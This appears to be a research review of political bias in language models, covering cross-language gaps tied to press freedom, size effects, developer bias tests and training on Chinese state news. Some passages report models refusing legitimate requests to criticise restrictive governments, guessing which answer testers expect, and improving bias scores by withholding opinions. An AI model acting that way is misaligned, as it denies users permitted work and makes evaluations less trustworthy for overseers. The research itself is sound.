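Two judge models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs in Anthropic's test, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%.

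The models also hedged more when arguing against a position than for one, adding more caveats and counterarguments. The gap averaged 0.43 points on a five-point scale and appeared in all 16 languages, ranging from 0.18 to 0.71. English and German had some of the largest gaps, and Swahili and Japanese some of the smallest. This resembles the name-swapping results of Elbouanani and colleagues, in which the models penalised the right in all six languages but most clearly in the Western ones. About 1% of all texts were refusals, and the models declined to argue against a position almost three times as often as for one.

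The link noted earlier between steadiness across languages and even-handedness is based on a correlation of −0.65 between the share of a model's variance due to language and its share of even pairs. Without Gemini 3 Flash, which was both the judge and the highest-scoring model, the correlation weakens to −0.53 and its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

### Small and large models

Language explained between 5.0% of the variance in neutral points, for Gemini 3 Flash, and 12.6%, for Solar Pro 3 from the South Korean company Upstage. Most of the developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so the study cannot show a general relationship with size. It does include two pairs from the same developer:

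| Developer | Model | Variance due to language | Pairs graded even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral Small | 8.0% | 97.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 7.2% | 98.8% |
| Cohere | Aya Expanse 32B | 10.2% | 69.2% |
| Cohere | Command A (larger) | 11.4% | 78.0% |

Mistral's larger model depended slightly less on language than its smaller one, while Cohere's larger model depended slightly more. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences. The larger model was more even-handed in both pairs, which is evidence that bias doesn't always grow with size. But the gap between the two developers is much wider than the gap within either pair, so training probably matters more here than size. Cohere's Aya and Command A are also separate products that differ in more than size.

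Most of the other models are their developers' cheaper, faster versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Grok 4 Fast. The results therefore provide little evidence about the most capable models.

A model that is fairly consistent across languages in writing tasks can still be inconsistent in other tasks. Mistral Large had one of the lowest language shares in the writing study, but in Barmettler's referendum test it gave the same answer in all four languages on only half of the votes. That test required a yes or no, so a small shift near the dividing line could reverse an answer. It also included Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers and is not among the writing study's 16 languages.

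## Questions about governments, asked in the local language and in English

Differences between languages follow press freedom more closely when the questions are about a particular government. They did not follow it in the questionnaires and writing tasks. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, and the Chinese answers were more favourable to China. They repeated the test for 37 other countries. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour it.

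The gap between Chinese and English answers was wider in the stronger models. But in the name-swapping experiments, the larger Qwen model gave more similar answers across languages than the smaller one.

### Paired answers about China

A rater who knows which answer came from a Chinese prompt may judge it differently. Waight and colleagues therefore translated every answer into the other language and showed raters both answers in English or both in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and chose the one that reflected better on the country, institution or leader in question. Waight and colleagues preregistered this test.

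On 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the Chinese-prompted answer 75.3% of the time. On 191 control questions that were not about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, no different from guessing. If Chinese prompts produced warmer answers on every topic, or if translation from Chinese made a text sound kinder, the assistants should have shown the same preference on the control questions.

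The 75.3% measures how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example of how the answers differ. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy, it answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on how you define democracy.

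The researchers also used language models as judges, with 828 questions about six countries, such as whether a named leader was a dictator. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. Prompting in Chinese did not clearly favour the governments of English-speaking countries, but it produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons, depending on the model and country. A friendlier view of China's partners in Chinese text might explain this, but national pride would not.

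### Questions from real users

Because researchers' questions can be more pointed than the ones people normally ask, Waight and colleagues repeated the test with 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. All the prompts and questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party. Every model gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

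The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat were about Chinese politics. In a hand-checked sample of 98 such conversations, 46 users wanted the model to write something, often for school or work, and 29 wanted information or an opinion. A slant could therefore reach readers through essays and reports as well as direct answers.

### Wider gaps in the stronger models

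The table shows how often the LLM judge rated the Chinese-prompted answer about China as the more favourable one.

| Developer | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet: 68.8% | Claude 3 Opus: 88.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5: 72.6% | GPT-4o: 84.0% |

Waight and colleagues describe this as an effect of model size, but neither pair of models isolates size from other possible differences. The developers have not published the models' sizes or training data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o belong to different generations, so GPT-4o may have learned from more Chinese text or had different instruction tuning. The Claude pair is a better test because both models come from the same release, but Anthropic could still have trained them differently.

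It is also unclear whether the stronger models' answers were further apart or just differed more reliably. Suppose the gap in favourability between the Chinese and English answers averages *g*, varies from question to question with a standard deviation of *s*, and follows a bell curve. The share of questions on which the Chinese answer wins is then

share = Φ(*g* / *s*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Sonnet's 68.8% corresponds to *g*/*s* = 0.49 and Opus's 88.2% to 1.19. Opus could therefore have an average gap 2.4 times as wide, or the same average gap with less than half the variation. For the OpenAI models, the ratio rises from 0.60 to 0.99.

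A stronger model can be more consistent across languages about European politicians and less consistent about China, possibly because the tasks differ. In the name-swapping task, better accuracy alone makes a model's labels more alike across languages. But there is no agreed answer to whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, and Chinese and English texts treat the question very differently. A stronger model may reproduce both kinds of text more faithfully, which would make its answers in the two languages differ more.

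This explanation is plausible but untested. A good test would give both tasks to two models that differ only in size.

### The audit of 37 countries

The China results cannot show whether press freedom matters, because they cover only one country's government. Waight and colleagues therefore compared answers in the local language with answers in English for 37 countries. They asked roughly 134 questions per country, most of them about institutions such as the government or parliament. They measured press freedom with the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders, averaged over 2022 and 2023.

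The researchers included a language only if at least 70% of its speakers lived in the country, and they excluded languages that GPT-4o translated poorly. The table lists the countries by press freedom and shows how many of the languages are Indo-European. That count includes Haitian Creole, which developed from French.

| Press freedom | Countries | Indo-European languages |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway, Sweden | 4 of 6 |
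| Satisfactory | Czechia, Iceland, Italy, Latvia, South Africa (Afrikaans) | 5 of 5 |
| Problematic | Armenia, Brazil, Bulgaria, Georgia, Greece, Haiti, Hungary, Israel, Japan, Malta, Nepal, Poland, Romania, Serbia, Slovenia, Ukraine | 11 of 16 |
| Difficult | Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Thailand, Uzbekistan | 0 of 4 |
| Very serious | India (Hindi), Pakistan (Urdu), Tajikistan, Türkiye, Turkmenistan, Vietnam | 3 of 6 |

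In all four models, the lower a country's press freedom, the more favourable the answers in the local language were relative to those in English. For the countries with the freest press, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models tended to be slightly less favourable in the local one. Waight and colleagues connect this with research suggesting that competition between news outlets encourages negative coverage.

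The pattern also appeared with other measures of media freedom from the Varieties of Democracy project. It was weaker for a government's technical ability to censor the internet. Haiti's government, for example, has little of this ability, but media freedom there is still limited.

The differences were much smaller for questions about leaders, especially in the Claude models. The researchers suggest this is because Claude avoids judging political figures. Another possible reason is that up to half of these questions were about opposition leaders, and an answer that praises an opposition leader may reflect well on the country without favouring its government.

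Press freedom is correlated with language family in this sample. Indo-European languages make up 20 of the 27 languages in the three freer groups but only 3 of the 10 in the two least free groups, which include all four Turkic languages. Press freedom is also correlated with the Western/non-Western divide, as 10 of the 11 countries in the two freest groups are European.

None of the researchers' checks holds language family constant. A useful check would compare only the Indo-European languages, which range from Norwegian at the free end to Tajik at the other. The amount of training text is a less likely explanation, because Icelandic and Estonian are in the free group but have much less text online than Turkish and Vietnamese.

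A control test also makes a general effect of language family less likely. When the researchers used the 37 languages to ask about the United States and China instead of the local country, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared. If models were simply more positive in Turkic languages, their answers about the United States should have been more favourable too.

### The rerun on current models

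All the models in the original study are now out of date, so the researchers repeated their tests for a companion website. Its page on China, *Model Audit*, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

The new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones. In the original test, a refusal went to the judge and usually lost to a real answer. The rerun dropped any question that a model refused in either language, which removed over a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also used a panel of six judges instead of one.

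DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small language gap, with the Chinese answer winning only 59% of comparisons. Its English answers were already strongly favourable to China, so the small gap does not make the model neutral. Some of the English answers described the political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", an official Chinese phrase.

*Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares the models with each other in the same language. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor *i* a strength λ so that

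P(*i* beats *j*) = λ*i* / (λ*i* + λ*j*)

Each model counts as two competitors, one in Chinese and one in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. A competitor with 40 times its opponent's strength should win 40 of 41 comparisons, or 98%. DeepSeek is therefore fairly consistent across languages but still strongly biased.

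The 37-country pattern also held. GPT-5.5's answers in the local language favoured those in power more where the media were less open, according to *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the researchers in Good Authority. *Cross-National Audit* lists refusal rates from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's remaining answers may therefore be unrepresentative, as models are more likely to refuse sensitive questions.

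The rerun does not settle the question about size. It compares different developers and successive releases, not small and large versions of one model.

### The developer's country and the language of the question

A model's answers about China can also depend on who built it. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) tested Chinese, American and other models for the benchmarking company Vals AI, using hundreds of open-ended questions in English, Russian, Spanish, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. His main comparison of languages includes 25 models, 10 of them Chinese and 11 American. Scores range from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable).

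Most models, American ones included, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences between languages were much larger in the Chinese models. But Chinese models did not always agree with the Chinese government. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and described extensive documentation.

Requiring a yes-or-no answer sometimes changed the results substantially, and models then reasoned more often about which answer the tester expected. The Chinese models were typically less favourable to China when they ran inside software for coding agents.

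*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) compared language and model origin more directly. They asked two American and two Chinese models to write about 30 issues concerning China and 30 concerning the United States. An LLM judge classified the texts as supportive, neutral or critical. The table shows the percentage of supportive texts minus the percentage of critical ones, calculated from their published results.

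| Model | China, in English | China, in Chinese | US, in English | US, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

Switching to Chinese made all four models more supportive on Chinese issues, by 17 to 43 points. The American models also became 5 to 7 points more supportive on US issues, so a small part of their shift on Chinese issues may come from a more positive tone overall in Chinese. The Chinese models became more critical on US issues, so a positive tone cannot explain their results.

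GPT-4o-mini shifted by 36 points on Chinese issues, close to the Chinese models' 41 and 43, whereas Llama shifted by only 17. The large difference Ozerov found between Chinese and American models may therefore not apply to older models or to writing tasks.

Overall, language mattered slightly more than origin. Lim and Röttger measured how much the distribution of stances changed with language and with origin, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average was 0.066 for language and 0.056 for origin. Language had the larger effect on many Chinese issues, while origin had the larger effect on most US issues.

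Buyl and colleagues extend the comparison to Russian and Arabic models in a study of how models describe political figures. Models developed in different regions differed in largely the same ways as answers in those regions' main languages. For instance, Western models and answers in English, French and Spanish were relatively favourable to many of the same kinds of people.

Language and origin are hard to separate in that study because developers choose which languages to train on. YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so its training data probably contains a larger share of Russian text than Claude's. Models from Arabic countries differed most from the rest, but the study included only two, with 9 and 30 billion parameters. Most of the Western models were much larger, so size could explain part of that difference.

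### Refusals to criticise, in English

Language models can treat governments that restrict speech more gently even when the prompts aren't in the local language. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked them to write protest flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. It used an Australian internet address and, according to ABC News, wrote the prompts in English.

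The models refused 14% of such requests about countries with permissive speech laws, such as Chile, Japan and the United States, and 34% of those about countries with restrictive laws, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Some models cited a general rule against criticising named leaders but still wrote the flyer when it was about Donald Trump or King Charles III. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the King of Thailand, it mentioned Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy.

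When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones. They were more likely to discourage protests against restrictive governments, but often because of the danger to protesters. The Oversight Board could not determine whether the refusals came from training text, safety training or deliberate restrictions.

These results are compatible with the finding that models are more favourable to China in Chinese. They show that state restrictions on speech may affect models in more than one way. A model could learn flattering claims from state media in Chinese, and also learn from English text that criticising the Chinese government is risky.

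### How well does press freedom explain the gap?

Models show little sign of describing the freest countries more favourably when prompted in those countries' languages. This is evidence against the most obvious alternative explanation, national sentiment. People may write more warmly about their own country even where the government doesn't control the press, but if they did so to a similar degree everywhere, Danish prompts should also produce more favourable answers about Denmark.

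People in less free countries may still be more patriotic, or more careful about what they write, and the audit cannot separate these possibilities from the effect of state media. The training experiment by Waight and colleagues provides better evidence of that effect. News scripted by the Chinese state shifted a model's answers more than other Chinese news on similar topics did. State media could have this effect without any plan to influence AI, and the researchers found no evidence of one.

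Using English as the baseline could also create a gap. English text may be especially critical of governments such as Turkmenistan's, leaving more room for a favourable shift in the local language, while the English answer about Denmark may already be favourable. The researchers repeated the audit on 30% of the questions with Spanish and Chinese as baselines, and the pattern remained for every model except Claude Sonnet when the baseline was Chinese. The gap is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to English, although Spanish text may be critical of many of the same governments.

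The judges are a smaller concern. In the original audits, GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude Opus judged the Claude models, so each judge graded some of its own answers. When GPT-4o regraded the Claude answers from the 37-country audit, the results were very similar. Correcting the China results with human labels also made little difference. But the pattern for the Claude models was somewhat weaker when the judge read both answers in the local language instead of English.

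Models may also use the language of a question to guess where the user lives. Ozerov tested this by telling models that a company in a particular country was using them. Some were more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States, even though the language stayed the same.

Ozerov found slightly more favourable answers in Simplified Chinese, which mainland China uses, than in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use. The difference was much larger in multiple-choice questions. Language family cannot explain this, since the two scripts can represent the same language. The result fits both explanations, because each script is a clue to the user's location and is also linked to text written under a different political system.

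A model that simply flattered the user's presumed country would do so in Danish as well as in Turkmen. Adapting to the user would produce the 37-country pattern only if the model matched what people in each country usually read or can safely say. It would probably learn to do that from text shaped by press control, so the two explanations overlap. Researchers could get a better idea of how much each contributes by asking about Turkmenistan in Turkmen while stating that the user lives in Sweden, and in English while stating that the user lives in Turkmenistan.

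## Does bias grow or shrink from one model release to the next?

Newer models score better on their developers' own tests of political bias, while several studies of open models find that larger models are more biased. These findings can both be true because a new release changes much more than size, and because the two groups of tests measure different things. Developers mostly test whether a model treats both sides alike, while researchers more often test which side its answers favor. Most of this evidence is in English, though one large study is Swedish.

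### Larger reward models favour the left more

Reward models allow a cleaner test of how size affects bias than most chatbots do. A reward model scores each answer, and developers train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model scores left-wing answers higher, the chatbot may learn to lean left.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. They then compared how reward models scored each side. Three existing open models, ranging from under half a billion to 13 billion parameters, all favoured the left, and the larger ones favoured it more. But the models also had different training data, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

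The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from three sizes of the Pythia language model (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters). They used four datasets of true and false statements, and rewarded true statements instead of answers that people liked. The reward models favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, and this preference usually grew with model size.

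The cause is unclear. At most about 2% of any dataset was political, and the researchers removed that part before training. They also trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words, to test whether left-wing statements are just worded more like the true ones. It reproduced the pattern on only one of the four datasets. The lean also varied by topic: it was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxes the reward models scored the right-wing statements higher.

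The comparison of Pythia sizes uses average raw scores, so some of the wider gap could come from larger models spreading all their scores more widely. Fulay and colleagues did not use these reward models to train a chatbot, so the experiment does not show how much of the political lean would carry over to one.

### Instruction tuning can matter more than size

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models. Most tests placed most of the models left of centre. Five base models did not lean left, but they answered so incoherently that Rozado considers this result inconclusive.

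A later study had more success with base models. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put questions from a large US election survey to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. They asked each question with the answers in two different orders, and dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose the first answer. The other three base models mostly gave the same answers in both orders.

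Instruction tuning moved all three models to the left. On the 2022 questions, the shift was 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama, on a scale where strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about 7 points apart. Llama moved least because its base version already leaned left. After tuning, all three scored around −2.75, close to the strong Democrats' average of −3.06. Llama is ten times the size of Qwen, so size made little difference to the tuned models' scores.

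Tuning may strengthen an existing political lean rather than create one. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that versions of the open model OLMo 3 from different training stages leaned in the same direction on policy issues and differed only in how strongly. The base versions gave a weak signal, which could mean weak leanings or difficulty following the instructions.

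Aldahoul and colleagues also found that tuning made the models more ideologically consistent, but their measure cannot separate consistency from strength. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of a model's answers. If *m* is the average answer, then

variance = 1 − *m*²

for any model that answers every question. A lower variance therefore always means a more one-sided set of answers. The models' mean variance of 0.60 corresponds to giving about 82% of answers on one side, and the median voter's 0.79 to about 73%. By this measure, a model can't become more consistent without also leaning further.

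### More capable models have more similar preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured consistency differently, by checking whether a model's choices fit together. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They then gave each outcome a value μ and an uncertainty σ² so that the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

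P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is worth one point more than *y* and both have a σ² of 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

The formula was a better fit for more capable models. These models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model choosing at random would have circular preferences in 25% of sets of three options, and the largest models had them in less than 1%.

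Mazeika and colleagues found that language models' preferences became more alike as the models became more capable. When they tested preferences on 150 US policy proposals, the models clustered tightly on the left of a map that also included simulated politicians. The researchers suggest that the models converge because they learn from much of the same text.

Mazeika and colleagues compared models across families and ranked them by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, so their results are evidence about capability, not size within one family. Less capable models may also look different from one another just because more of their answers are random. The political map shows that the models lean in a similar direction, but not whether the more capable ones lean further left.

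### Dozens of models, and rankings that change with the role

Surveys of many models find that most lean liberal. According to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that 76% of 43 models preferred the Democratic candidate for US president. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play over several turns, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average was not significantly different from zero.

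The degree of lean is harder to determine. Besides the survey questions, Aldahoul and colleagues gave 43 models 1,221 votes from the US Congress and 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and told each model to answer as a voter, a member of Congress or a judge. When answering as voters, all the models they placed on the scale were on the Democratic side, including recent ones such as GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Most looked more moderate when answering as judges and legislators.

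The order of the models also changed from role to role. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter, and Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse. The most liberal judges included Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and two other small models, while the larger Nemotron 3 120B was near the centre. Exler and colleagues found the opposite pattern with the German questionnaire. The smallest models may have struggled with the legal cases, since Llama 3.2 1B was the only model whose answers often changed when the researchers shuffled the options.

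Comparing dozens of models can give different answers about how size affects bias, depending on the task. In a separate analysis of the models' features, Aldahoul and colleagues found that models from non-profit organisations leaned more Democratic and that Grok models were the most conservative on average.

### What the developers report

OpenAI published its political bias test of about 500 questions in October 2025. The questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The model GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

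GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking scored about 30% lower than earlier models on OpenAI's measure of political bias, where a lower score means less bias. But bias had not fallen steadily with each new or more capable model. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, which came out almost a year later and was much better at reasoning. Charged liberal questions pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did.

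OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate in political conversations could be higher.

Anthropic published its own results a month later. Its test uses the paired requests described in the section on writing tasks, and the table shows how even-handed each model was. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

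| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference, so the table compares products more than the underlying models.

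A newer comparison leaves out the system prompt. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness (about 23 uneven pairs out of 1,350), up from 94.9% for Mythos 5 (about 69). Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Most of the improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user. With the system prompt that ordinary users get, the new model was about as even-handed as other recent Claude models.

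In October 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. Haiku is Anthropic's small model and Opus is much larger, so the equal scores suggest that size no longer matters on this test. However, a test on which every model scores 99% could hardly detect a difference between them.

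Neither company has published scores by language. OpenAI's detailed results are for US English, and it says only that early results elsewhere show the same main kinds of bias. These scores therefore cannot show whether newer models are more consistent across languages. The rerun by Waight and colleagues suggests that at least the gap between Chinese and English answers about China persists in newer models.

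### How both trends can be true

Comparing only a small model from one release with a large model from the next can wrongly suggest that bias falls with size. In a hypothetical example, a small model leans 10 points left and a large one 20. The developer then trains against bias, and in the next release the small model leans 4 points left and the large one 8. The new large model leans less than the old small one, even though the large model leans twice as far as the small one in both releases.

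Developers train their models to reduce political bias. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for certain character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. OpenAI built its political bias evaluation partly to help train its models.

An executive order from President Trump requires companies that do business with the US government to keep their chatbots free of political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Axios adds that the order's definition of bias favours the government's own position on contentious issues such as diversity programmes.

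A larger model may also learn more fully whatever its training rewards. It would lean further left if the reward model favours left-wing statements, and become more even-handed if the developer rewards even-handedness. This would explain why the larger Llama models lean further left on questionnaires, while Abboud and colleagues found the larger model more even-handed in both families they tested. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Researchers could train a small and a large model from the same family, with and without a reward for even-handedness, and see whether the reward reverses the effect of size.

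But a model can improve its score on a developer's test by learning not to volunteer opinions, and still take the left-wing side when a questionnaire forces it to choose. In Barmettler's Swiss comparison, newer models moved left as often as right. The recent models in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues still answered like Democratic voters. The evidence that releases are becoming less biased is therefore much stronger for how models treat users' requests than for which positions they take.

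### Can developers grade themselves?

Critics can reasonably object that developers choose tests that suit them. OpenAI wrote the questions and the reference answers, and used its own model as the grader. Its test is also a poor guide to which way a model leans. A chatbot that amplified the views of liberal and conservative users equally would score poorly even though it favoured neither side, and training it to stop would improve its score without changing any lean.

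The choice of test affects which models appear less biased. OpenAI presents GPT-5 as its least biased model so far, but GPT-5 ranked fifth of six models on Anthropic's test. Anthropic says other measures of political bias might give quite different results.

The choice of grader matters less for the overall ranking, though it can still affect individual models' scores. When Anthropic replaced Claude with GPT-5 as the grader on part of its test, the two sets of even-handedness scores correlated at 0.86. The scores differed most for Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*.

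Two competitors scored higher than Claude in Anthropic's test, so the results aren't obviously self-serving. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test. OpenAI's post gives only examples of its questions and a simplified version of its grading instructions.

Developers can train their models to do well on a public test, so outsiders need to write new questions as well as rerun the old ones. The Stochastic Parrot did this on a small scale with 36 new pairs of requests and a judge from outside Anthropic, which rated Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. A score of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 82% to 98%, so the test is too small to check a claim of 99%. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, June 2026) reported on a larger outside comparison, which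 found that six chatbots handled political questions very differently and that some had clear partisan slants.

### Texts for the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent independent test, asked six models to write in Swedish about 107 policy proposals before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. It combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and with neutral, positive and negative wordings, which gave 148,302 texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against).

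GPT mostly wrote balanced texts, which formed the majority on 77 of the 107 proposals when the wording was neutral. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles to one another. Grok differed most in its pattern of support, especially on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
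| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Allow the deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |

The other five models supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act, although these are politically opposed proposals. This is probably because the "neutral" wording was not entirely neutral. One such request asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites arguments in favour. The absolute scores are therefore weak evidence of what the models favour, but the differences between models are informative because all six received the same requests. Grok was more conservative than the others on every proposal in the table.

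The researchers compared the texts with the parties' positions on 97 of the proposals. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, though Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says that the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics and that none can be said to support a party.

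The scoring method may make the models look more centrist than they are. Parties' positions were always ±1 or ±2, never 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on each proposal, 1 or 2 points from every party, and the party with the mildest positions would look closest. This may be why GPT was almost exactly as close to the Centre Party as to the Social Democrats.

The statistical test was also weak and could easily have missed a real preference. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. For example, the difference between Grok's distances to the Social Democrats (1.49) and the Left Party (1.92) was not significant.

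Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar test in the United States, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and that Sweden is generally further left than the United States. Texts that look moderate in Sweden could therefore look left-wing in the United States.

The Swedish study tested only one model from each developer, so it can't show a trend across releases. Grok's results still suggest that a developer can move a model's politics away from those of other models. Kurtulus and Kruspe found the older Grok 3 mini closest to the German Greens, while the newer Grok in the Swedish study differed from the other models. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, connects that difference with Elon Musk's stated wish to bring Grok closer to his own views. Because the two studies used different tests and languages, comparing them gives only weak evidence of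 a change.

### What users notice

Users' ratings provide a check on bias that developers don't control. A study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in how popular models discussed contentious topics, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. If only Republicans had seen the slant, they might have been judging the answers from further right. Many of the models could take a more neutral stance when prompted to, and more users trusted those answers.

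The study appeared in May 2025, before GPT-5, so it does not show whether users have noticed the improvement that developers report. Repeating it with newer models would be a good test of the developers' claims. A stricter test would require equal approval from each side, the standard that the Center for Human-Compatible AI proposed.

A slant that users notice may not change their minds. In a randomised experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, American voters discussed a policy issue with a language model. The researchers found no persuasive effect when the model talked normally. When they told the model to argue for one side, voters' attitudes moved more than 10 percentage points further than without that instruction.

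## Training experiments: how opinions enter a model and spread between languages

Some researchers have tested what causes a model's political leanings by changing the model and measuring how its answers shift. Further training on Chinese state news made a model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, with weaker effects in most other languages. By contrast, training on left-wing or right-wing opinions in English shifted two models' answers in all five Western languages tested. These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of model size.

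### State news in the training text

Waight and colleagues first checked whether text from the Chinese state reaches training data. They compared two collections of what they call state-coordinated media with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training set built from Common Crawl. One collection holds about 531,000 newspaper articles that follow government scripts, and the other holds about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

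The researchers compared documents by looking for shared sequences of five words, and counted a similarity score of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a match. Two assistants read pairs of documents that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying between the documents or from a common source, and the other put the figure at 95%.

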